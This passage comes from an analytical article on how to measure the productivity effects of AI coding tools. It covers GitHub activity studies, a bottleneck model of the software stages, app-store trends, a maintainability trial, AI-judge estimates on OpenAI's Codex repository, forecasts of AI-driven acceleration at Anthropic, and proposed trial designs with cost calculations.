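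|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 30% |

The last column is the sum of the other three. Demirer and colleagues did not follow one group of developers through all three tools. The autocomplete users adopted autocomplete in 2022, and the agent users adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents contribute nothing to releases because they could not publish releases themselves.

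Some of the extra code seems to have ended up in new versions of software, which partly answers the objection that AI only inflates the counts. If agents had merely written wordier code, releases would not have risen. The number of lines per commit also didn't fall, as it would have if developers had merely split their work into smaller commits. But judging the tools by lines of code would suggest about 17 times as much output, while releases rose by less than a third.

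The number of releases is also an imperfect measure. A team that releases monthly makes 12 releases a year however much each one contains, so the count would miss a real gain. A team that starts releasing automatically after every merge will make far more releases without doing any more work. The value of what developers released could therefore have risen by more or less than 30%.

### How far to trust the estimates

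Demirer and colleagues could measure releases only for developers who had already made one in the weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 Claude Code users, compared with about 17,300 for commits, so part of the gap between the commit and release results may come from comparing different people. The release result also varies by tool, from a 29% increase for Claude Code to roughly zero for Codex and for GitHub's supervised agent.

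The percentages also give every developer equal weight. Suppose one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by 11%. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier activity gives an increase in total commits of roughly 70%, compared with 109% when every developer counts equally.

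Since nobody assigned the tools at random, adopters may have become busier for reasons that the matching didn't catch. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that their commits rose by 23%. Even if all of that was bias, most of the 109% increase in commits for supervised agents would remain. But a smaller bias could account for the 20% increase in releases.

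The study's results for autocomplete also do not match those of the company trials well. Commits rose by 36% in the GitHub data and 14% in the trials, while pull requests rose by 11% in the GitHub data and 26% in the trials. The difference in commits is larger than chance would usually produce. Developers on public projects may differ from employees, but the trials used random assignment, and in them the gain did not shrink between commits and pull requests.

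The data cover only public projects, so they leave out most commercial software. Microsoft's internal records for November 2025 show that the public traces identified 24% of the people using autonomous agents, although public projects accounted for 73% of those people's use. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so a release that fixed a serious fault counted the same as one that introduced it.

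All the agent users in the study adopted their tools in 2025. The gain in commits among early Claude Code users grew sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November, and models have improved a lot since, so the study's commit figures are probably too low for late 2026. It is unknown whether releases have kept pace with commits.

### Why the gain shrinks from stage to stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. Merging a pull request, for example, takes finished commits and a reviewer's time. How much the next stage gains depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of review time.

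Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is only 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the one before. The estimate is 0.75, so a 1% increase at one stage initially brings a 0.75% increase at the next. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If a team doubles the code it writes, the first stage after that grows by a factor of (0.75 × 2^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.43. Putting 1.43 back into the formula gives a factor of 1.25 for the next stage.

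| Stages after writing code | Gain if code doubles | Gain if code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +43% | +59% |
| 2 | +25% | +32% |
| 3 | +17% | +20% |
| 4 | +11% | +14% |
| 5 | +8% | +9% |

In the study's sequence, releases come five stages after lines of code. On these figures, a team that could produce any amount of code instantly would release only 9% more, which is only slightly better than a team that had doubled its code. As in Amdahl's law, the gain is limited because part of the work hasn't got any faster.

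The table makes the ceiling look more certain than it is. The researchers call their model highly stylised, and they chose both numbers to fit the results for autocomplete alone. They also assumed that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which would raise the gains.

The low elasticity also depends heavily on the steep drop from lines of code (228%) to files (51%), which wordier code would distort. Demirer and colleagues doubt that autocomplete made code wordier, because developers accept or reject each suggestion, but developers can accept wordy suggestions. If the calculation starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 and a θ of 0.7 give gains of 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% for the remaining stages. The measured gains were 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%, so this version fits about as well as the original,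 but an elasticity of 1 implies no ceiling.

Supervised agents also broke the pattern by raising the numbers of files, commits and pull requests far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. This is probably because agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes and preparing pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move to a different stage, and an agent that could reliably test and review code would do more to increase releases than one that wrote code even faster.

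### More apps, but not more use

More software is appearing in app stores, as we would expect if AI lets people finish more of it. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but it recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. There was no such increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

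People did not use the new apps more than earlier ones. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly level on Apple's and Google's stores and fell for Chrome extensions, where they were already falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

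Many of the extra apps may be poor, perhaps because testing and polishing them still takes as much human work as before. Or they may be as good as earlier ones but compete for the same amount of users' attention. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right. If the problem is attention, no improvement in coding, reviewing or testing would get the apps used more.

Demirer and colleagues go too far in arguing that the figures rule out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited users. A booking app for a village dentist may be worth a lot to a few dozen patients who never rate it. The number of apps that find an audience can also grow while their share falls. If monthly releases doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still reach ten ratings. Three months may also be too short for a good app to become known. The counts leave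 out both improvements to existing apps and software that companies build for themselves, which is where most professional developers work.

### Changing the code later

Developers may have to change released code for years, and code written quickly could be slow to change. *Echoes of AI* tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI than for those who didn't.

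This first comparison was not randomised. The researchers let people who preferred to work with AI do so, because they worried that participants would otherwise ignore the instructions. The AI group included more beginners in Java, which probably slowed it down, but its members may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

In the second phase, a randomised trial, another 75 developers each received a solution from the first phase and had to extend it without using AI.

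| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code that tests run | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.56 for time). The quality score is CodeHealth, an automatic measure that subtracts points for features known to make code hard to read. The first author works for CodeScene, which develops CodeHealth.

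The result is reassuring about large effects but leaves small ones uncertain. The researchers had planned for 128 people in the second phase and got 75. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more with AI-assisted code. Suppose a feature takes four hours to write by hand and AI saves 30.7% of that, or 74 minutes. Two later changes that each took 38 minutes longer would cancel that saving, while a single change that took 90 minutes less would more than double the total time saved.

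Among developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated method (a named block of code) more complicated, compared with 31% in the other group. Problems could build up this way, but the first group also simplified such methods more often, and overall quality scores hardly differed. The study tested a single extension of an application with about 2,500 lines, which is too little to show what happens after 50 changes to a large application.

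Nobody in the experiment handed the whole task to an agent, so it can't show what happens to code that agents write mostly by themselves. *Echoes of AI* also summarises a study of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up, but code complexity and the number of automatic warnings rose substantially. These increases suggest that the code may be harder to maintain, but they don't measure how long maintenance takes. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes the long-term effect of agents on maintainability as largely unexplored. It sets out a plan to have agents fix old bugs in real projects and compare their fixes with people's, but has no results yet.

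Future maintainers will often be agents too, and poor code may make their work more expensive. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 pull requests written by agents. When agents reviewed changes to code with low CodeHealth scores, they took more steps and read more text but made no more comments. The study is observational, so other features of those projects may explain the difference. If poor code does cause the extra work, part of its maintenance cost will be for computing, which a measure of developers' time would miss.

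## Other ways to measure, and what each one misses

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. Time was the most common category, but researchers measured even completion time in many ways. Some timed the work, while others asked developers to estimate the effect as a percentage or rate how strongly they agreed that the tool made them faster. Readers can often compare two such studies only on whether AI sped up or slowed down the work, not by how much.

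Of the 45 papers, 34 collected their data on a single occasion and only six followed developers over a long period. Wittig and colleagues also counted the confounders each paper discussed, meaning factors such as experience or task difficulty that might account for part of the result. The median was one among the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity. They found 44 different confounders, 21 of which appeared only in the paper on METR's early-2025 trial. A randomised result can still be right when a paper discusses few confounders, but it is hard to work out why it disagrees with another study's.

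Results also depended on the kind of evidence. About 71% of findings based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Among statistically tested findings, 54% were positive. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because Wittig and colleagues counted statistical results as neutral if they weren't significant, so a real benefit in a small study could be counted as neutral. Survey wording has the opposite effect, since a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse.

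One response to this variety is the SPACE framework, which Forsgren and colleagues published in 2021. It divides productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Completion time belongs under efficiency, and a count of pull requests under activity. Only five of the 27 productivity papers used the framework. SPACE is a useful checklist, but it has no rule for weighing the five dimensions against each other, so a team can't use it to decide whether a tool that saves an hour but leaves people exhausted is worth having.

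### Six alternatives

After its late-2025 trial ran into problems, METR listed several other ways to study developers. The table includes most of them and adds two more, a shared backlog (a list of requested work) and AI judges.

| Method | What researchers record | What they compare | Gaps it helps to close | Gaps it leaves or opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising developers | Each person's time and output | People with AI and people without | Withheld tasks, overlapping work | Refusals, few independent results |
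| Short intensive trials | Time and output over a few days | Work with and without AI | Refusals, secret AI use | Long work, learning |
| Shared backlog for a fixed period | Accepted work per person | Output with and without AI | Parallel work, unfinished tasks | Work outside the list |
| Activity data | Commits, pull requests, releases | Adopters before and after, or adopters and others | Short sessions, artificial tasks | Cause, effort, value |
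| Surveys of value | People's own estimates | Real work and imagined work without AI | New kinds of task, uncounted work | Accuracy |
| AI judges | Finished work and estimated unaided hours | Estimated hours and hours worked | The need for a group without AI | Value, errors by the judge |

METR also plans more evaluations of agents working alone. These show which tasks an agent can finish, but they can't show how much time a person saves because no developer is involved.

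### Changing who or what gets randomised

METR randomised tasks in both its trials. Researchers could randomise developers instead. Those in the AI group would then have no reason to hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand, and researchers would not have to separate time spent on AI tasks from time spent on no-AI tasks. Developers in the no-AI group might still avoid the tasks they dislike doing by hand, though. METR also expects more developers to refuse to take part, since half the participants would lose AI for the whole trial.

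This design also needs far more people. Some developers are simply faster than others, and that difference cancels out when each person works both ways. Suppose N developers do m tasks each. The standard error of AI's effect on log time is roughly

randomising tasks: 2w ÷ √(N × m)

randomising developers: 2 × √((b² + w² ÷ m) ÷ N)

Here w is the spread in log time between one person's tasks, and b is the spread between people. METR's second trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, or about 14 each. With invented but plausible spreads of 0.7 for w and 0.4 for b, the standard error is 0.05 when researchers randomise tasks and 0.12 when they randomise developers. Randomising developers would require about 320 of them to match the smaller error. Even unlimited tasks for the original 57 would only reduce the error to 0.11. The formulas assume that AI helps everyone equally. If it doesn't,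 randomising tasks has less of an advantage.

A short, intensive trial could reduce the number of developers who refuse to work without AI. METR thinks more would comply if the experiment were brief and perhaps better paid. They would risk losing AI for three days rather than months, and researchers could watch closely enough to notice secret use. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, three eight-hour days would cost $3,600 per person. Three days is long enough for a developer to run several agents and leave one working overnight, but too short to show whether people get better with practice.

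With a shared backlog, researchers fix the working period and count the tasks each person completes. An unfinished task adds nothing to the total, and two overlapping tasks count as two if both are accepted. The backlog has to be longer than anyone can finish, because a developer who runs out of tasks can't add to the count. In the 20-minute test of ParallelPilot, developers with the program completed an average of 5.69 out of six tickets, so at least 11 of the 16 must have finished all six. Researchers also have to set the value of each item beforehand, or ten spelling corrections will count for more than one repair to the payment system.

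### Reading the traces

Activity data cost much less per developer than any experiment and cover work that lasts for months. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find agents' work on GitHub. Agents may leave configuration files in a project, sign commits as co-authors, or put their names in the labels and branches of pull requests. By October 2025, between 15% and 20% of projects had such traces.

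The traces are incomplete. Over 40% of projects with signs of an agent had none on their commits, because developers can commit the agent's work themselves or turn its signature off. A researcher who treats unsigned commits as human work will put AI-assisted work in the comparison group, which tends to shrink the measured effect. The record also usually omits the first prompt and how closely anyone supervised the agent, so a commit that took a developer three minutes to request looks the same as one that took three hours of correction.

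Differences in workflow can also look like differences in quality. Robbes and colleagues report that projects merged 86.6% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 63.2% of those from GitHub Copilot's agent. But Codex users tend to revise the work privately before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Without the drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. Even with perfect traces, researchers would need a comparison group. The GitHub study of commits and releases had to construct one by matching developers across years.

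### Asking people about value

Surveys can measure benefits that logs don't record, such as a better decision or an avoided meeting. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The weakness is that respondents have to imagine the month of work used for comparison.

How a company runs such a survey matters too. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic cited a survey of its own staff, and judged the results weak evidence, partly because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that a third party question employees, managers or leaders. Redwood, which studies AI safety, would rather hear from people who understand the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample. That should reduce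 confused answers, but people who think a lot about AI forecasting may share the same expectations.

Changing the sample or the statistic between surveys can create a false trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that reported coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The earlier figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean but barely move a median. Uplift probably grew, but comparing the two surveys is a poor way to estimate how fast.

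### AI judges and the Codex repository

Epoch AI used the AI judging method from METR's transcript study on 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. About 500 accounts had contributed, but the analysis focuses on 41 core contributors who had permission to change the code directly.

Epoch AI had three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would need to reproduce a pull request without AI. It gave them the pull request's description, its commit messages, the number of lines changed in each file and a sample of the code. It told them to assume that the engineer already knew the project, and to leave out meetings and waiting for review. It divided the median estimate evenly over the days when the contributor made the commits, then added up each person's hours for each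 day.

| Quarter | Days of work by core contributors | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so the last column should be hard to explain without AI. The figure rises from 2% to 8%, but the 2% represents only two days, in the first weeks of a new project. The increase from about 1% in late 2025 is steeper and based on more data.

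The trend is more trustworthy than the level. The three judges agreed closely on which pull requests were larger, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true hours were twice the estimates, the last figure in the table would be 25.1% instead of 8.2%, because every day now rated at 12 hours would count as 24. If the estimates were too high, the figure would be lower. METR's check of its judge against human estimates doesn't apply here, because METR's judge read whole transcripts. Assigning hours to days by commit date adds another error, because an engineer who thinks about a design for three days and commits everything on the fourth will appear to have done four days' work in one.

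The estimates give only an upper bound on time saved. Suppose an engineer works for nine hours and merges three changes that would have taken 10, 8 and 8 hours by hand. The calculation gives 26 hours of work and a saving of 17. But without AI, the engineer might have built only the first change. In that case AI didn't save the other 16 hours, because nobody would have spent them. The bound also leaves out any time AI saved on work that wasn't merged, such as reviews, plans or abandoned experiments, and it holds only if the judges' estimates aren't too low.

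### How forecasters estimated one lab's speedup

The AI Futures Project relied on a still more indirect measure when it shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. They derive this from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the lab's pace at about twice its earlier rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

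METR's figure describes how quickly Anthropic's models improve rather than how quickly its staff finish tasks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the published measurement is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR also examined computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the 80%.

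A lab-wide measure avoids most of the problems with timed tasks. It covers planning, parallel agents, long projects and the work people choose to do, and code counts only if it leads to better models. But there is no identical lab working without AI to compare against, so researchers have to judge how much of the change comes from AI.

Converting the result into a gain per researcher takes further assumptions, and different assumptions give very different figures. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, argues that doubling overall progress through AI would take much more than doubling labour, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. She estimates that it would take a labour uplift of roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Kwa cites a simpler formula in which the speed of progress is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute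 held fixed, doubling progress would then take a labour uplift of about 3.5 times.

None of the forecasting methods that Lifland and colleagues summarise uses a timed trial. The methods extrapolate from METR's assessment, self-reported uplift, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. In August the group had still used METR's late-2025 trial, but only as a rough floor. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, based that floor on the trial's lowest speedup, 1.04 times. He estimated current coding uplift at 2 times, and also gave weight to the staff survey's 4 times and a private estimate of 1.7 times for research labour as a whole.

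### A two-week trial

Researchers who want a controlled comparison could combine several of these methods. Suppose they recruit 50 developers to improve a hotel booking system that none of them has seen. The system's owner writes more requests than anyone could finish in two weeks, leaves some vague, and gives each one points based on its value. The researchers then randomly assign half the developers to work with AI.

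Everyone has ten eight-hour days. Developers choose the order of their work, question the owner and write their own plans, all on the clock. Those with AI can run as many agents as they like. Reviewers who don't know who used AI accept each change or send it back, and corrections come out of the developer's remaining hours. At the end,

uplift in output = average accepted points with AI ÷ average accepted points without AI

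If average output is 90 with AI and 60 without, the uplift is 1.5. The researchers should also record reviewers' hours. If each developer works 80 hours, and reviewing that work takes 30 hours when it was done with AI and 15 when it wasn't, output per hour of everyone's time is 90/110 with AI and 60/95 without, which lowers the uplift to 1.3. Each group also needs its own reviewers, because many AI-assisted changes in a shared queue would delay the developers working without AI.

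Keeping the reviewers blind to who had AI will be difficult. The researchers can remove co-author lines and branch names, but Robbes and colleagues point out that AI models often document their changes more thoroughly than people do and tend to use emojis. An editor could put every description into the same format. The researchers could then ask reviewers to guess who had AI, and report how often they were right.

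The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the trial size needed. Here β is the logarithm of the uplift, and σ is the spread in log output between developers. The table uses an assumed value of 0.5 for σ.

| Uplift to detect | People needed | Paid hours | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 1,440 | $72,000 | $216,000 |
| 1.5 times | 50 | 4,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
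| 1.2 times | 240 | 19,200 | $960,000 | $2.9 million |

These figures don't include the reviewers or the owner, and the formula gives slightly too favorable results for groups as small as nine. The trial is affordable if AI has a large effect but very expensive if the effect is modest.

The 50-person trial costs so much because it takes 4,000 hours of work but yields only 50 independent results, one for each developer. The same hours would cover 2,000 two-hour tasks. Randomising which requests are done with AI within the two weeks would produce more results but spoil the comparison. A developer who saved three hours on a request with AI would spend them on a request without it, so total output would no longer show what AI had added.

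A better remedy is to test everyone before the trial with a day of similar work under the same conditions, so that the researchers can adjust for how productive each person already was. If scores on the test correlate with later output at 0.7, the trial needs only about half as many people. Having each developer work for two weeks with AI and two without would also remove differences between people, but it requires a second backlog, and everyone would know the system better in the second half.

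Some gaps remain however large the trial is. The result applies only to developers who would accept two weeks without AI, and the best-informed users may not be among them. Participants can choose between requests, so the trial captures some task substitution, but it misses the tools and experiments that people with agents would think of themselves. Two weeks is also too short to show how hard the code will be to maintain.

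### When a timed task is enough

METR also lists a return to fixed tasks as an option. These have become more attractive in one respect, because participants can't withhold tasks they didn't choose. Developers who refuse to give up AI for half of their real work may also be willing to do without it for an hour-long exercise.

A timed task suits a decision about one short step that a person does in a single sitting. Suppose a company wants to choose between two ways of showing developers what an agent has changed. It can plant the same five faults in a piece of code, randomly assign each developer one display, and record how long they take and how many faults they find. The test doesn't need a group without AI, so developers' refusal to work without it isn't a problem. Planning, parallel work and the choice of tasks don't matter much either, because the company only wants to know which display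 better helps people check code.

The same applies to the 200 nearly identical edits discussed earlier. Fixed tasks are also useful for comparing successive tools, provided that the task stays the same, the participants are similar, and the solution isn't in the newer model's training data. Researchers can then report that one tool shortened that task by 30%, along with how many people finished and how good the results were, without applying the figure to a developer's whole week.
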